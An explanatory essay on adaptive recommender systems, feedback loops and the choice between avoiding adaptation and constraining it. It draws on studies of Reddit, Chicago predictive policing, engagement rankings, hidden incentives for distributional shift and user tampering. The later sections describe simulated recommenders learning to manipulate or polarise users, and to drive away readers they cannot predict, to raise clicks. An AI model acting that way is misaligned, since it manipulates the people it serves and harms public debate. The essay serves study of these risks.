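# Whether to avoid adaptive machine-learning systems or constrain what they adapt toward when they harm society

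## Adaptive systems and the two options

An adaptive system is a computer system whose behaviour changes in response to what people do, without an engineer changing it. Social media feeds, video recommendations and the word suggestions on a phone all work this way. People also respond to the system, so the two keep changing each other's behaviour, which can harm users or public debate even though nobody intended it. To prevent that harm, a developer can either build a system that does not adapt or constrain what the system adapts toward.

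*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022), a review of research on such systems, opens with two cases. One concerns Reddit, a site where people post links and vote them up or down. In 2014, users circulated stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence there. As people clicked on the pictures and voted for them, Reddit's ranking showed them to more people, who also clicked and voted. The ranking was simple. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), Reddit orders posts within each community by a "hot score", a set formula that combines a post's votes with its age.

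*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) provides experimental evidence that this loop exists. Researchers gave randomly chosen Reddit posts an extra up-vote, and those posts ended with higher scores than untreated ones. The study attributes most of the gain to visibility, since the extra vote moved a post up the page, more people saw it, and the great majority of votes on Reddit are up-votes. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's feed of popular posts, r/popular, is consistent with this, though it only observed the feed. It found that comments and recent votes did most to raise a post's odds of staying near the top.

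The other case is the Chicago police's Strategic Subjects List. In 2013 the department listed 426 people whom a statistical model had rated at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Matias and Wright describe a spiral in which officers on patrol recorded whom they met, the software used those records to move the same people up the list, and the list led officers back to them. Researchers have measured only part of this spiral. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people not on it. Over the following year, those listed were 50% more likely to have a contact card, on which officers record an encounter, and 39% more likely to have any dealings with the police, though officers may just have recorded more of their encounters. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

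That last result matters because the model calculated scores from arrests. The version that Saunders and colleagues studied counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. A later version used eight attributes, including prior arrests for violent offences, according to the city's description of the *Strategic Subject List* data. A street stop alone would therefore not have raised anyone's score. However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, and such an arrest could feed into a later score. Only nine listed people were arrested for a shooting, against five in the matched group, so it is plausible but unproven that being listed led to arrests that then raised people's scores in Chicago. The scoring grew far beyond the pilot. The Chicago Office of Inspector General, in *OIG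 Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), counted 399,412 people with a score by July 2018. Everyone the police had arrested since August 2012 received a score, whether or not they were convicted. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

A non-adaptive system follows a fixed rule and does not learn from its users' behaviour. The usual example is a list ordered by date. People change the list when they post something, but clicking on an item does not move it up. Reddit's formula was also fixed, but its ranking was adaptive because the formula took in readers' reactions.

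### Three forms of adaptation

Most of the debate concerns recommenders, the systems that select and order what a person sees, as in a social media feed. A recommender has an objective, the measurable quantity its builders want it to increase. On a commercial platform, this is often some kind of engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Reddit's formula uses vote counts to promote popular items. Machine-learning recommenders use data to predict which items will raise the objective, and they can adapt in three ways.

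Retraining is the simplest form of adaptation. The developer fits the model again, often on a schedule, to a new record of what people clicked and watched. This record, not an engineer, determines what the new version will favour. But the people in the record were looking at what the previous version had selected. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that standard methods overlook this because they treat a viewer's preferences as fixed quantities to be estimated.

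They illustrate the point with a small model of boredom, which has two rules:

- attention at the next step = 0.5 × present attention + quality of the video just shown
- watch time = quality of the video × present attention

Suppose that attention starts at 2 and every video has a quality of 1. Attention and watch time then both stay at 2. If the recommender shows one poor video, of quality 0.5, watch time falls to 1 and attention drops to 1.5, so the next good video gets a watch time of 1.5 instead of 2. A recommender that treats watch time as a measure of taste will lower its estimate of the viewer's interest in that good video, although its own earlier choice caused the fall. Real viewers are more complicated, and the model only shows how this error can arise.

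A system can also tailor its output to one person. Matias and Wright give the example of a phone's predictive keyboard, which adjusts its suggestions to the messages its owner writes. The suggestions then shape the owner's next messages, and the writing becomes less creative. The system can do this without changing the underlying model, by consulting a growing history of the person's behaviour. A feed that keeps using each user's history is therefore still adaptive after its developer stops retraining it.

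The remaining form is planning by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its objective, the total reward over a sequence of actions. Unlike a recommender that only predicts the next click, one trained this way may show an item that brings no immediate reward if doing so increases later reward. One way this can happen is that the item changes the user's preferences. Dean and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can manipulate viewers' preferences in this way without anyone intending it. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender learns to shift people's opinions to increase later engagement.

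These forms often occur together. According to Matias's 2023 *Nature* article, *Humans and algorithms work together*, YouTube's recommendations could draw on a person's past behaviour, the overlap between different people's viewing and what is popular at the same time.

### Which harms come from adaptation

Many harms that involve algorithms have nothing to do with adaptation and need different remedies. Some come from defects, which are errors in a system or its data. One example is the arrest of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom immigration agents tackled in his Chicago home in 2017. Matias and Wright attribute the arrest to the Strategic Subjects List, but his lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center, in *Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez Clears Name after Nightmare Immigration Raid*, trace it to a false entry in a different police record, the "Gang Database". In the settlement, the police admitted that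 they could not verify that he belonged to a gang (The Intercept, 2018). A false entry needs to be corrected whether or not the database ever changes in other ways.

Misuse is a deliberate act by a person, such as the theft of the photographs. Members of several Reddit communities also committed misuse by manipulating the site's ranking to amplify hatred, until the company banned those communities. Bias in a fixed model is a separate problem. For example, a facial recognition program may misidentify members of one group more often than others, and an auditor can detect this by comparing error rates.

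When adaptation causes harm, every part of the system may be working as its designers intended. One way to isolate adaptation's share of the harm is to imagine the same people, with the same motives, using a list that ignored their reactions. The photographs would still have appeared on Reddit. Gossip sites published them too, and Matias and Wright say that adaptive algorithms amplify injustice but do not create it on their own. Massanari (2017), in *#Gamergate and The Fappening*, links the episode to many factors besides the ranking, including how easily users could open new accounts and communities and how the company governed the site. Adaptation added the viewers that each round of votes brought in, but Matias and Wright do not estimate how many there were.

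An auditor looking for bias would not have caught this. Matias and Wright argue that bias is a fault in something that ought to judge impartially, whereas adaptive algorithms "work like a mirror rather than an independent, impartial judge". Reddit's ranking reflected what was popular, as it was built to do. If it had amplified stolen pictures of famous men just as strongly, it would have passed a test of equal treatment, but society would have been no better off. The same would be true if Chicago's list had also led the police to overpolice white neighbourhoods. Audits are also limited because they examine a system as it stands on one day, and an adaptive system will behave differently later.

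Their claim that adaptive algorithms "cannot be tested for bias" goes too far, though. The mirror image suits Reddit better than Chicago, where the score was meant to predict something that later events could confirm or refute. Saunders and colleagues reported, for instance, that only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims in the year after the list appeared had been on it. An auditor could also compare such errors across groups. But even if the errors were equal, the audit would not show how the list would affect police behaviour over the following year, which is the question adaptation raises.

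### What each option gives up

Two values are at stake: a system's usefulness to the person using it, and the condition of the public sphere, the shared space in which citizens learn about and discuss common affairs. Dean and colleagues recall that recommenders began as help for people facing a "deluge" of articles, songs and videos. Most of their usefulness still comes from finding the item a person wants in a very large supply. One sign of the public sphere's condition is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Recommenders are at most one influence on that gap. Matias and Wright note that polarisation in the United States is older than these algorithms, and that politicians and media companies that profit from conflict help to keep it up.

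A feed's usefulness to its users and its effect on the public sphere should not be combined into a single score. Users can judge whether a feed is useful and leave if it isn't, but nobody can leave the public sphere, since even a person who never opens a social media site lives under governments chosen by people who do. A feed might therefore please each of its users and still leave them all with a worse picture of one another, and a platform that measured only satisfaction or engagement would count that as a success.

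Adaptation does not always harm the public sphere either. In the summer of 2020, Black Lives Matter activists organised protests and hashtags. Matias and Wright describe how ranking algorithms promoted the movement, journalists responded to the attention by changing how they wrote about police violence, and more people then came to the protests and posted about them. This was the same kind of loop that had spread the stolen photographs.

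When a system harms society because it adapts, the developer can remove the adaptation or constrain it. Removing it prevents the harm it caused, but also loses the usefulness that came from learning and any amplification that served public debate. Constraining it can preserve much of that value, but some of the harm may remain. A constraint on the objective changes the system's reward, for example by adding a social goal to engagement. A constraint on influence limits how the system may raise its reward, for example by barring it from gaining through changes in users' preferences. Either kind can reduce engagement and usefulness. Either also requires someone to define the harm in terms a machine can measure, and to make sure the constraint keeps working as the system and its users change.

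Whether to avoid adaptation or constrain it depends largely on how much of a system's usefulness comes from adaptation and how well constraints hold. The answers may differ between parts of one product. A platform could order political posts by date and still let its spam filter learn.

Avoiding adaptation is also a narrower step than banning a system. In June 2020 the city council of Santa Cruz, California, unanimously banned predictive policing, nearly a decade after the city had been among the first to adopt it (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020). Matias and Wright think a ban is appropriate when the harms strongly outweigh the benefits and nobody has found a way to manage the harms. They warn against banning the algorithms that moderate content. Those algorithms have known problems of discrimination, but without them millions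 of people would face more threats and abuse.

### Responses that can accompany either option

Matias and Wright's list of possible responses starts with banning the algorithm and changing it, but includes others. One is to exclude people who steer an algorithm in harmful directions, as Reddit did. They are doubtful about restricting the data that algorithms receive, because they know of no evidence that this steers feedback in a better direction. They are also doubtful about relying on more diverse teams, because the new members often lack the standing to change much.

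Testing before release looks more promising. A developer can run a recommender against software that imitates people reading a feed. The test is only as good as the imitation, and Dean and colleagues observe that most such simulators ignore how a recommender changes what creators produce. For problems that appear after release, Matias and Wright point to the stock market. In 2010, rapid selling by people set off rapid selling by trading algorithms, and investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. Authorities there use "circuit breakers", which limit or halt trading when signs of such a spiral appear. A platform could halt a feed in a similar way if it knew which signs to watch for.

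Another approach is to change how people behave and leave the software as it is. Instagram's experience shows why that may be necessary. In 2012 the company restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, but the promoters adapted and gained popularity. A fixed rule would not have stopped them either, because people adapt to fixed rules too. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* (Matias, 2023) instead tested messages that encouraged readers to fact-check articles from unreliable sources, in a field experiment across 1,104 online discussions. Readers did more checking, and the unaltered ranking algorithm moved those articles down by as much as 25 positions on average. If the articles had been listed by date, the messages might still have left readers better informed, but they would not have changed the articles' positions.

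## How learning from people's behaviour can cause harm

In a social media feed, one turn of the loop between the system and its users has four steps:

1. The system places some items where people will see them.
2. People react. They can only click on items they see, and they click more on items near the top.
3. The system records the reactions and treats them as evidence of what people want.
4. It uses the updated record to choose and order the next items.

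The record in step 3 partly reflects the system's own earlier choices, as with the Reddit posts that gained from one extra up-vote. People may also come to like what they keep seeing, or dislike it and leave, and either way the next record will differ from the last.

*Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (Trilling, 2024) points out that loops like this also form without an algorithm. A person who reads only news that agrees with them may become surer of their views and then choose news that agrees with them even more. Journalists and politicians who follow each other on social media keep reacting to each other. A feed that did not adapt would leave both loops in place.

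Most feedback loops also don't continue to an extreme. If they did, radicalisation should be everywhere by now, given how long recommenders have existed. Trilling gives several reasons why it isn't. Some loops correct themselves. For example, a person whose feed fills up with sport loses interest and clicks on something else, and the system then shows less sport. Effects also level off, since attitudes can only become so extreme and people have other influences in their lives. Platforms differ too. One study he cites found a loop towards extreme content on YouTube but not on Reddit or the social network Gab.

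Even a feedback loop that corrects itself before reaching an extreme can settle at a level that is bad for people, and some loops do get out of control. Trilling writes that researchers have linked social media dynamics to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the United States Capitol.

Matias and Wright name six patterns that feedback between people and algorithms can produce:

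- Reinforcing: a personalised system makes someone's beliefs and behaviour more consistent with their past, which makes personal change harder.
- Herding: a system encourages people to do what is already popular, as the Billboard music charts did before recommenders existed.
- Suppressing: a system learns to hide something from a group, for example by showing fewer job advertisements to women because past exclusion has driven them away from those jobs.
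- Clustering: a system treats people who have never met as a group because they behave alike online.
- Dividing: opposing groups become more separate and more hostile, and understand each other less as people.
- Optimising: a system steers people towards behaviour that benefits someone else, as when Uber's software nudges drivers to take fewer breaks.

Most of these outcomes can also do good. Clustering can bring together patients with the same illness, who then campaign for better care, and suppression can slow the spread of false information meant to discourage people of colour from voting. Matias and Wright say that nobody yet fully understands how these outcomes come about. Two recent experiments show some of how herding and dividing happen.

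### A ranking that rewards engagement

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested how a news ranking and its readers affect each other. They recruited United States residents online, balanced by gender and political affiliation. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then chose one article to read from a list of ten about a single event, two from each of five political positions. Afterwards they reported whether they would "like" or share it on social media.

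In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 people saw the articles in random order, which let the researchers measure three habits. Each article was about 9% more likely to get a click than a similar one just below it, so the top article of ten was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one. People also chose articles from their own political position more often than chance would predict, about one and a half times as often at the extremes and twice as often in the centre. Finally, about 50% of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

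In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw lists that changed in response to earlier participants. The researchers compared two rules. Under the neutral rule, everyone shared one list, and each click added one point to an article's popularity. Under the engagement rule, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had separate lists, and an article gained 101 points when someone liked or shared it, instead of one point for a click. The researchers ran each rule three times on each topic, for a total of 24 runs of about 253 choices each.

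Under the engagement rule, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and about 15% to 20% less on centrist news. Centrist participants showed no significant change. Clicks shifted toward extreme articles because people with extreme views liked and shared the most, which moved the articles they preferred up their side's list. More moderate people on the same side then found those articles near the top and clicked on them too.

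The average distance of clicked articles from the political centre increased on every topic, though not significantly on climate change. The gap between what the left and the right clicked on widened on every topic except gender policies. A weakness of the main tests is that they treated clicks as independent, although each click affected the list that the next person saw. The results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three runs per topic and rule were too few for a test that compared whole runs.

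Both rankings in this experiment learned from every click, so comparing them helps in deciding whether to avoid adaptation or constrain it. Under the neutral rule, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while far-left articles averaged 6.0 and far-right ones 7.7. Under the engagement rule, far-right articles averaged 3.2 in the right-leaning list, above centrist ones at 5.5. Learning from clicks therefore did not favour the extremes by itself, at least with these readers and articles. The extra clicks on extreme articles came from what the ranking counted and whose reactions it counted.

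The experiment cannot separate the effect of personalisation from that of the reward for likes and shares, because the engagement rule combined them. In the researchers' simulations, which used the habits measured in the first experiment, each increased both extreme and divided reading, and personalisation had the stronger effect. The reward of 101 points was also at the top of the range they simulated. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the effect could be larger on a real platform, where people can engage with a post in more ways, but they have not tested this.

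They also measured clicks, not opinions. Each person saw only one list per topic, so the ranking changed which articles sat at the top but had little chance to change anyone's taste. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, provide evidence that a loop can change people's judgement as well. In their experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with AI systems amplified people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. They attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate biases and partly to how people perceive such systems. However, their participants made perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to political opinions in a feed.

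### Hidden incentives to change the audience

The ranking in those experiments only added up points. A machine-learning recommender works towards an objective, which gives it another way to affect its audience. If its objective is to predict what people will click, it can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study that possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. The "distribution" is the mix of cases a system meets. If a program learned to predict car crashes in summer, snow will change that mix, but the shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause the snow. A recommender can cause a shift by changing who uses the service, for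 instance if inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. It can also change what the same readers want. Seeing a false story makes people more likely to believe it, and so presumably more interested in similar stories.

Such shifts aren't always bad. If a collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. The alarm has changed its future inputs, as its designers wanted. A news recommender can improve its score by making its readers more predictable, but its designers wanted it to predict the interests readers already had.

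Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a system's performance. They call the incentive hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, however much training it received, and revealed if it would. For example, a recommender that learns only by comparing each prediction with the click that follows has a hidden incentive to drive away unpredictable readers. Losing them would make its later predictions more accurate, but nothing in its training connects today's recommendation with next month's audience.

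A change in the training method can reveal a system's incentive to change its surroundings, even if the objective stays the same. Krueger and colleagues showed this mainly with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and makes small random changes to the settings that control how each copy learns. Each copy may still be learning only from its latest prediction. But a copy that happens to have made its surroundings easier to predict will score better at the next selection and be copied, so selection rewards a long-term effect that the copies' own training does not.

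To detect this, the researchers built two "unit tests", tasks so small that a system will almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In both, a system can score well either in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it changes them.

In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that vary around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A system fails the test to the extent that it makes this deliberately bad prediction, lowering its accuracy now to raise it later.

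The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, in which a system plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the system to count only its present reward, so it ought to defect every time. They want it to defect because cooperating here stands for any behaviour that gives up some reward now to make the future more rewarding, and a system that counts only the present should have no reason to do that.

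Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Under population-based training they often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. Failure also occurred without selection over longer periods. Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, was set to count only immediate reward and used no population, yet 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. The system usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which earned 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which earned −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting. This failure needed a contrived start, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a fixed opening state. Without them, the system always learned to defect.

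Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article always increased that type of reader's interest in similar articles. How much such readers liked the article also affected how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the readership and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. Among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, those with population-based training changed their readers more than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, recommenders with population-based training changed their readers less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems can act on the incentive to change readers.

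The researchers wrote the shift into this simulation, which they describe as "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results also held only if readers came and went faster than their interests changed. The experiments do show that an objective doesn't determine how a system will pursue it. A company that never uses population-based training makes a similar selection by hand if it tests several versions of a recommender on the public and keeps whichever one retains the most users. Even if each version predicts only the next click, the company could end up with the one that has done most to change its users.

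### User tampering

The incentive appears without outer selection in a recommender that plans by reinforcement learning, because its training counts later rewards. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) explain how such a system could learn to change people's opinions. They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. The diagram has separate points for each moment, so a loop becomes a chain running forward in time.

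A simple version of the diagram contains the recommendation, the system's record of the user's recent behaviour, and the reward, which the system calculates from that record. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the diagram also needs a quantity for the opinions and interests that the system cannot see. These affect what the user clicks on, and can change because of what the user reads. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

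Adding it creates two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward. On the path that designers intend, a recommendation leads to a click, and the click earns a reward. The path that worries Kasirzadeh and Evans is longer:

recommendation → user's opinions → user's later clicks → later reward

A recommender system can learn to change people's opinions in ways that increase clicks, even if it has no concept of an opinion. It only has to discover that certain recommendations tend to be followed by more clicks later.

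Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions, because a system that could learn to tamper may not do so:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's opinions and would increase its expected reward by doing so.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences.

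The second definition makes the idea precise, but it also covers some harmless cases. A music service might play a few accessible jazz records because listeners who acquire the taste will use the service more. It would not have played them if tastes never changed, so it meets the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. Similarly, meeting this definition shows that a system benefits from changing people, but not that the change harms them.

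To find out whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation. A Q-learning system showed a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned one point per click and valued later clicks almost as much as immediate ones. It could see how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on, but not the user's opinions. There were five simulated users, each with a starting probability of clicking on each kind of post:

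| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The simulation also modelled polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rose on average, up to a maximum of 0.75. The reverse happened for right-wing users, and the centrist did not change. The researchers based this rule on studies in which seeing a lot of content from the other side often made people more polarised.

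A made-up calculation shows why a system might then show people posts that they dislike. It is not from the paper, although it starts from the moderate left user's figures. Suppose that a user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.3 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Each right-wing post shown multiplies the first figure by 1.1, up to 0.75. The system has 30 posts to show:

- If it shows only left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.3 = 9 clicks.
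- If it shows ten right-wing posts first, it can expect only 10 × 0.1 = 1 click from them. But they raise the probability of a click on a left-wing post to 0.3 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 0.78, which the limit reduces to 0.75. The remaining twenty posts are left-wing and yield 20 × 0.75 = 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

A system that looked only one post ahead would never start this sequence, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. The sequence gets fewer clicks at first and only moves ahead at the fifteenth post. Its advantage depends on the polarising effect. If right-wing posts left the user unchanged, the same sequence would yield 7 clicks instead of 9, and a system trained on such users would learn to avoid it. If each right-wing post raised the figure by 2% instead of 10%, showing even one would lower the total. Whether tampering increases clicks on a real platform therefore depends on how much a single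 recommendation changes a person, and the 10% used here is an assumption.

In the simulation, the system learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts on centrist and left-wing content, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what the user already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the trained system on four users it had not been trained on, including an "extremely left" one with a 0.5 probability of clicking on left-wing posts. The same three phases appeared.

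The system may not have gained much from this tampering. A crude baseline, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had the best click rate so far, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept leading to the tampering strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The result could also be grounds for optimism, because it suggests that preventing tampering need not reduce engagement much. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about a third of the baseline's random posts would have come from the side that the user opposed, so the baseline benefited from some polarisation too.

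The main limitation is that the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. The result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use such an effect without being told to and without seeing the user's opinions. It does not show that real people respond this way or that any real platform tampers with its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than an industrial recommender and that it tells us less about how tampering would look in practice. They also used a basic form of Q-learning because mathematicians have proved that it converges on the best strategy. Commercial systems generally use versions based on large neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless strategy even when tampering would produce a higher reward.

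The thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) trained systems in another simulation of political opinion, with incentives designed to encourage manipulation. It also cautions that its results do not prove that tampering is happening now, or even that current algorithms are capable of it.

### Planning recommenders on real platforms

Companies use the kind of recommender that could learn to tamper. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The test compared a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to plan across a session with one that always chose the best next item. Planning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

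Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried planning over much longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that aims to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. Kuaishou first tested it on a live-streaming feed with the aim of increasing total revenue, which rose by 38.64%. It then tested the method on 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time increased by 0.131% and the share of users who returned each week by 0.021%, which the company considers a large gain at its scale. Kuaishou has also tested OneRec, a recommender trained partly by reinforcement learning, on feeds with 400 million daily users. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec now handles all requests in Kuaishou's local services section.

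These figures measure use or spending, which would rise whether a system found better videos or changed what its viewers wanted. The large gain in *RecoMind* came within single sessions, so a better order of videos seems a more likely explanation than a change of opinion. Longer-term planning gives a system more time to affect people. Kuaishou's gains in watch time and retention from such planning were very small, and its large gain in live-streaming revenue does not show whether viewers' preferences changed.

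Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. Almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people from gaming them, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that independent researchers find access difficult or impossible to get. A company could examine its own system but would have little reason to publish evidence that it manipulates its users. It would also struggle to apply the definition Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, because that requires training the same system on people whose preferences don't change with what they see, and no platform has such users.

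## Systems that do not adapt, and the argument for choosing them

A developer who wants to avoid adaptation has to choose something else to order the items. The main options are:

- A chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.
- An editor's selection, in which a person picks the items, as on a newspaper's front page.
- A fixed rule that ignores people's reactions, such as sorting by price, distance or the alphabet.
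- A frozen model, meaning a machine-learning system that its developer has stopped training. Whether it is really non-adaptive depends on what information it still receives.

Users can change a chronological feed by following or unfollowing accounts, but the system infers nothing further from these instructions.

Removing the loop doesn't make a list neutral. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which each followed account gets a share of the user's attention proportional to how much it posts. An account that writes half the posts gets half the attention, however little the user cares about them. Editors can also rebuild the loop by hand if they check the traffic figures every morning and pick more of whatever did well. A frozen model that learned from its training data that angry headlines get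 clicks will keep favouring them, although it won't learn to favour anything worse. Frozen models also go out of date, and a developer who retrains one on new clicks every few months has a slow adaptive system.

### Hard cases

The definition is harder to apply when one part of a system is fixed and another part responds to people. A common example is a frozen ranker that still takes in each user's latest clicks, which is adaptive for the same reason that Reddit's fixed formula is. Freezing the ranker prevents some harm, because it can't learn new ways to raise engagement or change as its audience changes. But it can keep using the methods it has already learned, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did with users it had not encountered before. To make the ranker non-adaptive, the developer would also have to stop giving it recent clicks.

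A "most popular today" list adapts to readers as a group but shows everyone the same items, so it cannot exploit one reader's weaknesses or show opposing groups different news. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) compared the activity of a million users on four platforms and found that echo chambers, in which people mostly interact with and hear from those who agree with them, dominated Facebook and Twitter but not Reddit or Gab. This is some evidence that feeds tailored to users' preferences encourage echo chambers, though the platforms differ in many other ways, including who uses them.

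People still herd when a system does not adapt. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment on trending feeds, found that the top post drew a disproportionate share of attention whatever it contained. It also describes an earlier experiment in which separate groups of people chose from the same songs. When listeners could see a ranking and download counts, listening became more unequal and harder to predict, and a song's quality explained only part of its success. A list ranked by popularity would still have spread the stolen photographs on Reddit.

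Another product might order posts strictly by date but fill the feed with accounts that an algorithm once suggested. The ordering does not adapt, so clicks do not move an inflammatory post higher, but the selection of accounts still reflects what the algorithm learned, perhaps years earlier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* similarly traces amplification to account recommendations, search and content moderation as well as ranking, and questions whether any "neutral baseline" exists for measuring it. If the product has stopped suggesting accounts, the influence of past suggestions should fade as the user follows and unfollows people. If it still suggests them, the product as a whole is adaptive, even though its feed is chronological.

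A spam filter that learns from users' reports is adaptive, and most people would want to keep it. If the developer froze it, a hostile group could no longer teach it to block someone by reporting their messages, but spammers would soon learn to get past it. Users rarely report on messages that the filter has already hidden, so a sender blocked by mistake may stay blocked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in hiring software, which learns only how well the people it selected performed. The definition identifies systems in which a loop can form, but a developer still has to ask whether the loop does more harm than good.

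### Does learning cause the harm?

Abstention here means choosing a non-adaptive system in order to prevent the harm that adaptation causes. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The harm comes from learning from people's behaviour.
2. No available constraint is known to remove it.
3. The harm is hard to detect or undo.
4. What remains without adaptation is useful enough.

Removing learning from a system achieves little unless learning causes the harm. The clearest evidence that it can cause harm is a mathematical model of police patrols by Ensign and colleagues. The model has one officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn with red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The balls are the system's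 record of crime, which determines where the officer looks next.

Suppose that both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. An officer who picked one at random each day would eventually learn this, but an officer who used the urn would not, because the proportion of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If the rates differ even slightly, so that 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other turn up a crime, the urn ends up sending the officer to the second neighbourhood almost all the time. The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. In proportion to drug use, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%.

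This depends on the system learning mainly from crimes that officers find. Residents also report crimes, and the researchers assume they do so at the true rate wherever the police go. If reports and discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct share. The simulations imitate prediction software from PredPol, whose chief executive said in KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* that the company never uses arrest data or predicts drug crimes. If so, the Oakland figures show what such software could do with drug records, not what PredPol's customers experienced.

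The harm from social media feeds may come from their goal rather than from learning. The neutral ranking that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested learned from every click, yet it put centrist articles near the top. Companies tune feeds to increase session length and return visits because they can sell that attention to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A feed that learned to increase something else might not cause the same harm.

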